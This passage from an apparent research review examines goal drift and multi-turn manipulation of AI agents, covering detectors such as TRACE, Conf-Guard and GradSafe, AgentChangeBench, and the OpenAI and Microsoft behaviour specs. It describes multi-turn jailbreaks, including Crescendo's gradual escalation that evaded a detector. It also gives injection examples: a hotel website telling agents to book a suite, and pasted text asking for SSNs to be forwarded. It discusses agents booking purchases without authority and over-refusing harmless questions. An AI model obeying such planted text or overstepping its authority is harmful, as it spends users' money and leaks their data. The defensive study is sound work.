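The researchers trained the model on 4,000 attacks, 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 harmless conversations on sensitive subjects. Each sensitive conversation escalated gradually towards a request that sounded risky but was acceptable, so the training data included legitimate gradual shifts as well as malicious ones.

Across seven kinds of attack, this training cut the average success rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 74.9% to 14.5%, compared with 31.4% under the best competing defence. For Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 77.0% to 13.8%. During attacks, the model found at least one sign of manipulation in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns, while the share stayed near zero in harmless conversations. This fits the idea that evidence builds up over a conversation. But some attacks end as soon as they succeed, so in conversations that reach turn 7, the attack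 is more likely to have failed in earlier turns.

TRACE complied fully with 93.3% of requests in two tests of unnecessary refusal, almost the same rate as the original Llama model. Both tests consist of single prompts, so they don't measure how often TRACE would refuse someone who gradually reached a sensitive but legitimate question, even though its training prepared it for such users.

Nobody in the Denver conversation is trying to manipulate the agent, so a list of manipulation signs would help little there. Weighing two interpretations could help more if the agent did it before opening the payment page.

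### Guaranteeing a detection rate

Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, offer a guarantee about the share of attacks that a system will stop. Their method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique for setting thresholds. At each turn, the system computes a safety score, and it ends the conversation if the score falls to the threshold or below. To set the threshold, a developer collects *n* attacks and labels the turn at which each first produced a harmful reply. The developer then picks the least strict threshold that would have stopped at least

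(*n* + 1) × *γ*

of the attacks in time, where *γ* is the desired share. With 60 attacks and a target of 95%, the formula gives 57.95, so the threshold must stop 58 of the 60. The theorem then guarantees a probability of at least 95% that the system will stop a new attack before the user receives a harmful reply.

The guarantee holds for any number of attacks, but a small sample can make it useless. With 15 attacks and a target of 95%, the formula requires catching 15.2 of the 15. No score cutoff can achieve this, so the system has to end every conversation at the start.

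The theorem assumes that the new attack and the collected ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probabilities. This allows turns within a conversation to depend on each other and attackers to adapt as they go. The assumption fails if attackers invent new methods after the developer has set the threshold. Conf-Guard met its target detection rate in most cases, but not all, when tested on strategies missing from the collected attacks.

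The theorem limits missed attacks but not false alarms, which depend on the quality of the safety score. The table shows the share of attacks that got past Conf-Guard when the researchers set it to end 5% of harmless conversations.

| Source of the attacks | Judging the model's reply | Judging the user's message before a reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.8% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.1% | 11.1% |
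| People | 19.8% | 61.6% |

Human-written attacks were much harder to stop. The harmless conversations in that test were real chatbot conversations from the WildChat collection, and they may also have been harder to distinguish from attacks. Real users change plans, but nobody had labeled where this happened, so the result doesn't give a false positive rate for legitimate shifts.

Conf-Guard is also limited by the scores it uses. One score comes from an existing safety classifier, and most of the classifiers in the study judge a single turn. Another measures how far a turn's embedding lies from the five most similar turns in a set of harmless conversations. An abrupt question about an unusual subject would score high on this measure, but a series of ordinary-looking steps would not. A developer who wanted a guarantee about goal drift would also need a sample of drifting conversations, each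 labeled with the last turn at which the agent could acceptably have stopped. People could disagree about which turn that is.

### Signals inside the model

A program with access to the model can examine its internal activity as well as its words. Dongre and colleagues cite early work by Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), who measured "task drift" from changes in a model's internal activity and proposed ways to flag when a model had probably lost its original task.

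*Goal-Drift Probes* (2026) tries to predict an agent's mistakes using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, carried out household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld. Probes identified which kind of task it was doing with a balanced accuracy of 83.4%. They also predicted three steps ahead whether it would fail, with an AUC of 0.989. On new collections of runs, the AUC was between 0.88 and 0.91, and a similar experiment with Llama 3 8B gave 0.97 to 0.98. An agent in difficulty may take longer, so a probe could do well using only the number of steps already taken. But after the researchers removed this information with a linear method, the AUC was still at least 0.939.

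These probes predict failure, which differs from goal drift. An agent may keep looking for a mug and never find one. Different kinds of failure also produced similar internal patterns, which suggests that the probes detect trouble in general more than a change of goal. The Denver agent was not in trouble, since it was about to complete a booking. In ALFWorld, no user changes the task halfway through, so the results can't show whether a probe would mistake a valid change for drift.

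*Latent Adversarial Detection* examines how a model's internal activity changes over a conversation. It reports that multi-turn prompt injections move this activity along a much longer path than harmless conversations do, because the attacker builds trust, then pivots, then escalates. A user who legitimately covers several subjects might also produce a long path.

*From Drift to Snap*, an exploratory post on the forum LessWrong, describes 26 long conversations in which Llama 3.1 70B seemed to start violating its instructions suddenly, around turn 10, rather than drifting away from them gradually. If that is typical, a cumulative alarm would have little evidence to add up before the violation. But the student recorded the model's activity only every five turns, so a change that took several turns could have looked sudden.

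Typos can also make probes less reliable. *Latent Undertow* found that about three common typos per message lowered one prompt-injection probe's detection rate by 12 percentage points at a 1% false positive rate.

Sheta and colleagues give the clearest example of how much the harmless conversations matter. They adapted GradSafe, which was designed to detect unsafe single prompts. GradSafe calculates how a model's parameters would have to change to make a reply beginning with "Sure" more likely. Unsafe prompts tend to produce changes in a similar direction, so GradSafe compares the direction for each new prompt with the average for known unsafe ones. They applied it to groups of consecutive user messages and scored each conversation by its highest-scoring group.

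Using groups of three messages, the detector distinguished 537 human-written attacks from 183 harmless synthetic conversations with an AUC of 0.98. When 2,000 real conversations from WildChat replaced the synthetic ones, the AUC fell to 0.76. A threshold that wrongly flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. A few of those flags may have been justified, because some of the real conversations contained jailbreak templates that the researchers counted as harmless.

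The detector did worse when given more of the conversation. Its AUC on the real conversations was 0.81 with single messages and 0.74 with all of the user's messages. The researchers think harmless messages dilute the signal from the harmful one. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, using all the messages worked best, though the AUC was only 0.59.

The detector did no better than chance on Crescendo, an automated attack that starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually. For 149 successful attacks, the AUC was 0.50 with single messages and 0.31 with groups of three. With groups of three, a randomly chosen harmless conversation scored higher than a randomly chosen attack about 70% of the time. Crescendo's messages were neutral and formal, and the harmful content appeared in the model's replies, which the detector did not analyze. A gradual approach can therefore defeat a detector that has some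 success with other attacks, though the small steps may not be the whole reason, because the human-written attacks also differed from Crescendo in style and wording.

### How many alarms would be right?

Even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms if drift is rare. Suppose that 1% of conversations drift, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 conversations, 100 drift and the detector catches 90. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 conversations without drift. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, are right. In general, if *b* is the share of conversations that drift, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate,

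precision = *b* *r* / (*b* *r* + (1 − *b*) *f*).

A detector's precision can therefore be far higher in a published test than in deployment. Hu and colleagues report 95.9% precision, but 42% of their test conversations were attacks. The table shows the precision the formula gives for several detectors if attacks made up 1% of conversations. The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the tests used different attacks and different harmless conversations.

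| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 92.1% | 2.8% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in the same test | 78.3% | 5.8% | 12% |
| Yan and colleagues, with the running total | 88.7% | 7.9% | 10% |
| Yan and colleagues, without the running total | 93.8% | 13.8% | 6% |
| Sheta and colleagues, single messages | 50.8% | 10.0% | 5% |

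The 1% is an illustration, and goal drift could be much more common than attacks among agents that work for days. If 20% of conversations drifted, 82% of the alarms from the detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would be correct. Long conversations also give a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. If it checks every turn and has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on each one, it will flag about 39% of 50-turn conversations that have no drift.

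A second check can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose another detector with the same error rates examined the 585 flagged conversations and made its mistakes independently of the first. It would keep 81 of the 90 real cases and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so 77% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But two detectors that both respond to changes of topic would not make independent mistakes. An employee who had finished with the report and moved on to planning the April trip would probably set off a false alarm in both.

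## When should an agent follow the conversation and when should it hold to the task?

A detector can show, at best, that a conversation has moved away from its original task. The agent still has to decide whether to follow. People often start with a vague request, look at the first results and then ask for something else. An agent that kept to its first instruction would be of little use to them. But in the Denver example, the same readiness to follow the user leads the agent from an odd hotel charge to a payment page.

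In most tests of goal drift, one goal is correct and every argument against it is a distraction, so an agent that ignored all such arguments would get full marks. To test whether an agent can adapt when the user's goal changes, researchers need users who really do change what they want.

### Customers with more than one goal

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) is such a test, with 315 customer service tasks (50 in banking, 100 for an airline and 165 in retail). A language model plays the customer, and the agent under test uses tools to look up records, unlock bank cards or change flights. The customer has an ordered list of goals, hidden from the agent, such as proving their identity, reviewing transactions and disputing one of them. The customer moves to the next goal after four turns on the same one, after a helpful step by the agent, or when the agent asks whether there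 is anything else.

The customers have five personalities, and each changes goals in its own way. A patient customer says "While I have you on the line", a bargain hunter says "Speaking of saving money", and a nervous one says "Oh no, I just realized". All three phrases mark the transition, and the last resembles the touched-off changes in Yang's telephone calls. Rana and colleagues acknowledge that their customers often announce a change explicitly and that they did not test implicit drift.

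They used four measures. Task success combines three scores:

success = 0.25 *C* + 0.45 *A* + 0.30 *B*,

where *C* is how much of the required information the agent gives the customer, *A* is how many of the required actions it completes, and *B* is how well it follows rules such as checking identity before unlocking a card. On the new airline tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 61.6%, 66.9% and 81.3% on these, which gives 69.9%.

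Tool efficiency combines the share of tool calls that run successfully (weighted 0.6) and the share with valid inputs (weighted 0.4). Redundancy is the share of calls that repeat an identical call within three turns or exceed a limit of two calls to the same function in one batch.

The last measure is recovery time, which is recorded as three separate counts: the number of turns after a goal change until the agent acknowledges the new goal, until it uses a relevant tool, and until it achieves the goal. If the customer changes goal at turn 10 and these events happen at turns 12, 13 and 15, the recovery times are 2, 3 and 5 turns. A change counts as recovered if the agent acknowledges it and does not transfer the customer to a human.

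The table shows task success and the share of changes recovered, in percent. The researchers adapted some tasks from an earlier benchmark and wrote the others themselves.

| Tasks | GPT-4o: success | GPT-4o: recovered | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: success | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: recovered | Gemini 2.5 Flash: success | Gemini 2.5 Flash: recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 51.3 | 79.3 | 57.5 | 58.5 | 27.9 | 57.7 |
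| Airline, adapted | 64.8 | 91.6 | 60.4 | 90.7 | 54.0 | 32.1 |
| Airline, new | 59.5 | 92.2 | 69.9 | 79.2 | 40.7 | not measured |
| Retail, adapted | 62.3 | 91.9 | 79.6 | 89.5 | 64.8 | 67.8 |
| Retail, new | 50.7 | 88.0 | 61.6 | 91.8 | 51.3 | 53.5 |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results, which conflict with its summary in places. The summary gives Gemini a recovery rate of 48.6% on the new airline tasks, but according to the appendix, the researchers ran out of credits to measure it. The summary also presents Claude's results on the adapted retail tasks as results on the new ones.

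Tool efficiency was above 95% for every model, but the agents made many redundant calls. On the new retail tasks, 89% of GPT-4o's calls were redundant (591 of 663), and the other two models' rates were 66% and 76%. On the new airline tasks, the rates were only 14% to 24%.

When agents failed to recover from a change of goal, they nearly always transferred the customer to a human. In every set of results, recoveries and transfers together account for at least 96% of changes. On the adapted airline tasks, for example, Gemini recovered from 32.1% of changes and transferred the customer after the other 67.9%. Lower recovery rates therefore don't necessarily mean that an agent was worse at noticing changes. The agents almost never ignored a new goal for the rest of the conversation, though they sometimes took several turns to respond.

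Some transfers may have been sensible. In a transcript that Rana and colleagues published, the customer asks about wire transfer limits, and GPT-4o has no access to that information, so it transfers the customer. The rates are also based on different numbers of changes, from 28 for Gemini to 227 for Claude on the same adapted airline tasks, probably in part because conversations that end early never reach the later goals.

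The same transcript shows another limit of the test. The customer's first message asks the agent to unlock a card and then dispute a charge, so the customer has not changed their mind when the conversation moves to the dispute. The researchers did not test conflicting or overlapping goals, so their agents rarely had to decide whether a new request replaced the old one. Making that decision is much of the difficulty in the Denver case.

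### Holding on too long

In *When Users Change Their Mind* and *Inherited Goal Drift*, some agents carried on as before after their requests or instructions had changed. An agent can miss a change through habit, so these failures don't show that strict instructions make agents harder to redirect. Arike and colleagues reduced drift by telling the agent that it had a "one and only goal". That wording might have made it harder for a user to withdraw the goal later, but no user in their experiment tried to. A fair test would give agents weaker and stronger versions of the same instruction, then have someone entitled to change the goal do so.

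### Four rules for the Denver agent

An agent could hold to its first instruction, follow the latest message, follow whoever has authority over the task, or ask when the stakes rise. The table applies each rule to five ways the Denver conversation could continue after the agent has listed three cheaper hotels.

| What happens next | Hold to the first instruction | Follow the latest message | Follow whoever has authority | Ask when the stakes rise |
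|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employee says, "Leave the report and book the second one for April 14 to 16." | Wrong: the agent continues the report | Right | Right | Right, with an extra question |
| The employee says, "Make that the February report instead." | Wrong | Right | Right | No answer, since little is at stake |
| The employee says that the second one looks good and mentions a trip in April. | Safe, but may miss a request | May buy an unwanted trip | No clear answer | Right |
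| The hotel's website tells AI agents to reserve a suite. | Right | Wrong, if the agent treats the website's text as a message | Right | Safe, but the question is needless |
| The employee asks for a booking, but the company has barred the agent from booking travel. | Right | Wrong | Right: the agent declines and explains | Wrong: the employee can't give permission |

An agent that holds to its first instruction avoids every unwanted purchase, but this works as a general rule only if nobody is allowed to change the task. An agent that follows the latest message goes wrong when that message comes from the wrong source or isn't an instruction, such as when a user gives an opinion about a hotel by saying "The second one looks good."

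Considering who has authority is enough to decide four of the five cases. It is not enough in the original conversation, because the employee is entitled to request a room but may not have requested one. The agent can find out by asking, but it could not work out which month's report to write from a rule about when to ask.

The rules therefore work best together. A change of task is valid if it comes from someone with authority over the task, expresses a decision and stays within limits set by anyone with higher authority. If valid instructions conflict, the agent should follow the latest one. If the agent still can't tell whether it has received an instruction, and a mistake would be serious, it should ask.

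A valid new instruction doesn't always cancel the old one. A hotel booking doesn't contradict the request for the March report or make it irrelevant, so under OpenAI's rule both requests still apply. If the employee says only "book the second one", the agent should make the booking and then return to the receipts.

### Why a smooth transition settles nothing

How naturally an instruction follows from the conversation doesn't show whether an agent should act on it. After a list of hotels, the employee's "Book the second one" and a request for a suite planted on the website both fit the topic, but only the employee can authorise a purchase. The employee can also change the subject abruptly and still give a valid instruction, such as "Forget the report and cancel my Chicago flight." An agent that trusted smooth transitions and resisted abrupt ones would accept the website's text and question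 the employee.

Authority can be unclear even within one message. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since replaced, a user pastes an article on productivity and asks for help summarising it in an email. The pasted text ends with a request to search the user's mail for "SSN" (Social Security number) and forward any matches to a stranger. The request is in the user's message, but the user may never have read it. OpenAI recommends that the assistant draft the summary, point out the odd request and not act on it unless the user asks again.

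The cost of a mistake also matters. Let *p* be the probability that the employee wants the trip booked, *L* the cost of an unwanted booking and *c* the cost of asking. Booking without asking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*, so asking is better when

*c* < (1 − *p*) *L*.

Suppose the flight and room cost $700 with no refund, the agent is 80% sure, and a question takes a dollar's worth of the employee's time. Booking without asking then has an expected cost of $140, so the agent should ask. It would need to be about 99.9% sure to skip the question. If the employee could get a full refund with two dollars' worth of effort, the expected cost would be only 40 cents. By this calculation, the agent could book first and tell the employee afterwards.

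The same words can therefore call for different actions depending on the hotel's refund policy. But if the company has barred the agent from booking travel, a free cancellation policy doesn't give it permission.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's rules are stricter than the cost calculation. Under the 2025 text, the model should consider what users probably want, but it should not pursue goals in ways that their instructions neither state nor logically require. In one of its examples, when a user is having difficulty with a colleague, the model may suggest how to approach the colleague but must not send a message to the colleague on its own initiative. By the same reasoning, the Denver agent may suggest hotels, but it may not book one just because the employee would probably like it.

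The same document discourages needless questions. OpenAI wanted models to assume that users have the goals of an average, reasonable person and, when an instruction is unclear, to make a safe guess and state their assumptions. When the employee asks about the weather in Denver, the agent should answer without asking a question first.

The October 2026 version discusses inferred intent more directly. According to passages that Mowshowitz quotes, a model can fail people by following their instructions only literally, but it can also undermine their agency by privately deciding what they "really" want. The model may help users think about what they would want on reflection, but it should not treat its prediction of their choice as "a decision the user has already made".

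This principle and the cost calculation disagree about a refundable booking. Under the calculation, the agent may act on a good guess if a mistake would do little harm, but the principle requires the employee to decide, however good the guess. Acting on the guess saves the user time and questions. However, the agent has to estimate both its own confidence and the harm a mistake would do, and an agent that has already lost track of its task may estimate both badly.

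The new version also has a section on context, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. Mowshowitz summarises the advice as adjusting to a user's history without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of a request. The agent could thus use a record of the employee's past trips to help choose a room after the employee has asked for one, but not as a substitute for the request.

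OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains why the company wants models to follow a ranking of instructions rather than their own idea of what benefits humanity. If models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. OpenAI prefers to leave people free to make those judgments, even when some would disagree with the result.

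These rules describe intended behaviour. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that OpenAI says its publicly available models do not yet fully reflect them. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases.

Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, as emphasising character and virtue, while OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action. He thinks the October revision may have widened the gap. Violations of a rule such as "get approval before buying anything" are easy to identify. Good judgement can handle situations that no rule covers, but two sensible people could disagree about whether the employee had approved the purchase.

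Microsoft has published a draft code of conduct for its own models. The 37-page document is about keeping humans in meaningful control and will guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). In *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Reuters story, Microsoft AI's chief executive Mustafa Suleyman calls it a constitution of sorts for future models.

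THE Journal reported in September 2026 that the draft code ranks human control above finishing a task, and requires models to fail a task if they could complete it only by working around the rules. An agent that followed it would leave the April trip unbooked if it needed approval and couldn't get it. The priority on human control gives less guidance when people disagree. If the employee wants the room and the finance department has forbidden travel bookings, the agent also needs to know whose decision counts.

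### Announcing a change and recording the task

The simplest remedy is for the agent to say when it thinks the task is changing. The Denver agent could write, "I'm putting the March report aside to look at April hotels. I haven't booked anything." This would turn a stepwise transition into a marked one and give the employee a clear chance to object.

The announcement takes only a sentence or two, but its benefits are unproven. Rana and colleagues measured how soon agents acknowledged a new goal, not whether acknowledging it prevented mistakes. Users may also overlook the announcement, as many students did when the software connected them to the wrong conversation. An agent shouldn't take silence as approval, because its own messages have no authority under OpenAI's ranking.

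A written task record does not depend on the user noticing a remark. The 2025 *Model Spec* proposed one for the agreed scope of autonomy, including the tools the agent may use and the most it may spend. Every record also had to include a time limit, after which the agent would stop until someone confirmed a new scope. Any agents it delegated work to had to follow the same limits.

Unlike a reminder in the prompt, such a record lets other software enforce the limits. If the record for the expense report set the spending limit at $0, the payment system could reject the Denver booking no matter how the model interpreted the conversation. The employee would then have to approve a new limit.

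An agent can also use a record to keep track of unfinished work. The banking agents in *AgentChangeBench* had a tool for parking a task with a note about how to resume it, and another for returning to it. The Denver agent could use tools like these to park the March report and note which receipts it had already sorted. None of the benchmark's four measures shows how much the tools helped.

The main evidence for keeping a record comes from Zhang, Cao and colleagues, whose system improved scores by listing the active requirements before answering. The list has to be up to date. If the employee asks for February and the record still says March, the agent will have a written reason to prepare the wrong report. An agent that can freely edit its record could make the opposite mistake by replacing "prepare the report" with "book the trip". Software could prevent this by requiring the user's approval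 for any change to the goal or spending limit, but the user would then have to answer more questions.

### Asking before irreversible actions

An agent can also save its questions for actions that are hard to undo. In the 2025 text, a user asks the model to unsubscribe from newsletters and delete old promotional emails. In the recommended reply, the model offers to show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. OpenAI also recommended backups and trial runs. If an agent can make an action reversible, it may not need to ask right away. The Denver agent, for example, could put a free hold on the room, if the hotel offers one, and let the employee decide later.

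The strongest objection to confirmations is that frequent ones annoy people and become routine. OpenAI warned that if an agent's scope is so narrow that it needs approval for trivial actions, users could learn to confirm everything automatically. A user who has clicked "yes" to twenty harmless requests may then approve a payment without checking it.

The earlier calculation assumed that the employee would read the question. Suppose instead that the employee approves an unwanted booking without reading with probability *a*. Asking then has an expected cost of

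*c* + (1 − *p*) *a* *L*.

With the earlier figures, this is $1 if the employee always reads the question, $71 if the employee approves half of the unwanted bookings by habit, and $141 if the employee approves all of them. In the last case, asking is slightly worse than booking without asking, and the company may wrongly believe that somebody checked.

*AgentChangeBench* provides some evidence that asking too many questions can hurt an agent's performance. GPT-4o scored only 11.4% for giving customers the required information on the new retail tasks. Rana and colleagues blame excessive requests for confirmation, which took the place of the information. But Claude and Gemini also scored below 15%, so the tasks may have contributed. In the published transcript, the customer complains about having to repeat details and says, "Let's get this moving." That customer was a language model instructed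 to be impatient, so the complaint can't show how often real users get annoyed.

Agents can ask less often by combining questions. In the same transcript, GPT-4o listed the card it would unlock and the charge it would dispute, and the user approved both with a single "YES". For the April trip, the agent could include the flight, the hotel, the dates and the total price in one question. The question should also be specific. Users are less likely to approve "Book the Alder Hotel for two nights, $360, no refund?" by accident than "Shall I continue?", though someone who approves out of habit could still miss the price.

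### Starting afresh and training

When the employee confirms that the April trip is a new task, the agent could also handle it in a new conversation. The new prompt would contain the hotel, the dates and the spending limit, without twenty turns about receipts. Work on the report would continue in the original conversation.

Related experiments give this idea some support. Şenol's models kept their accuracy when a correct summary replaced the history, but Li, Li and colleagues found that removing a model's earlier replies hurt performance on some tasks. A new conversation won't help if the agent receives its predecessor's whole transcript, because the agent may continue the drift. If the agent starts again without checking with the user, it could write its own misunderstanding into the new prompt as the official task.

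Users may not know when an agent has lost part of its context. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that ChatGPT shortened conversations too long for the model, giving priority to the newest and most relevant material, and that users might not realise this or know what the model could still see. In a conversation that had moved to hotels, the request for the March report might seem neither new nor relevant, and so might be cut. Keeping the task record outside the conversation would prevent this loss.

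Developers can also train agents to stay within their job. In one of OpenAI's examples, the developer of a recipe app has limited the model to recipes and cooking advice. When a user asks for sports news, the model should decline and offer help with cooking. This rule suits a recipe app, where the developer has authority over the user, but an expense agent that treated every digression this way would refuse a harmless question about the weather. It might also refuse to discuss the usual price of a Denver hotel, which it needs to know to check the receipt.

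Training that rewards only resistance could make this worse. One way to avoid the problem is to follow TRACE, whose training data included legitimate gradual shifts as well as attacks. Training for task anchoring could likewise pair conversations that differ in a single message. In one, the employee would say that the second hotel looks good, and the agent should ask whether to book it. In the other, the employee would say to book it, and the agent should go ahead. The two conversations would be equally smooth, so the agent could learn to tell them apart only by what the employee had authorised.
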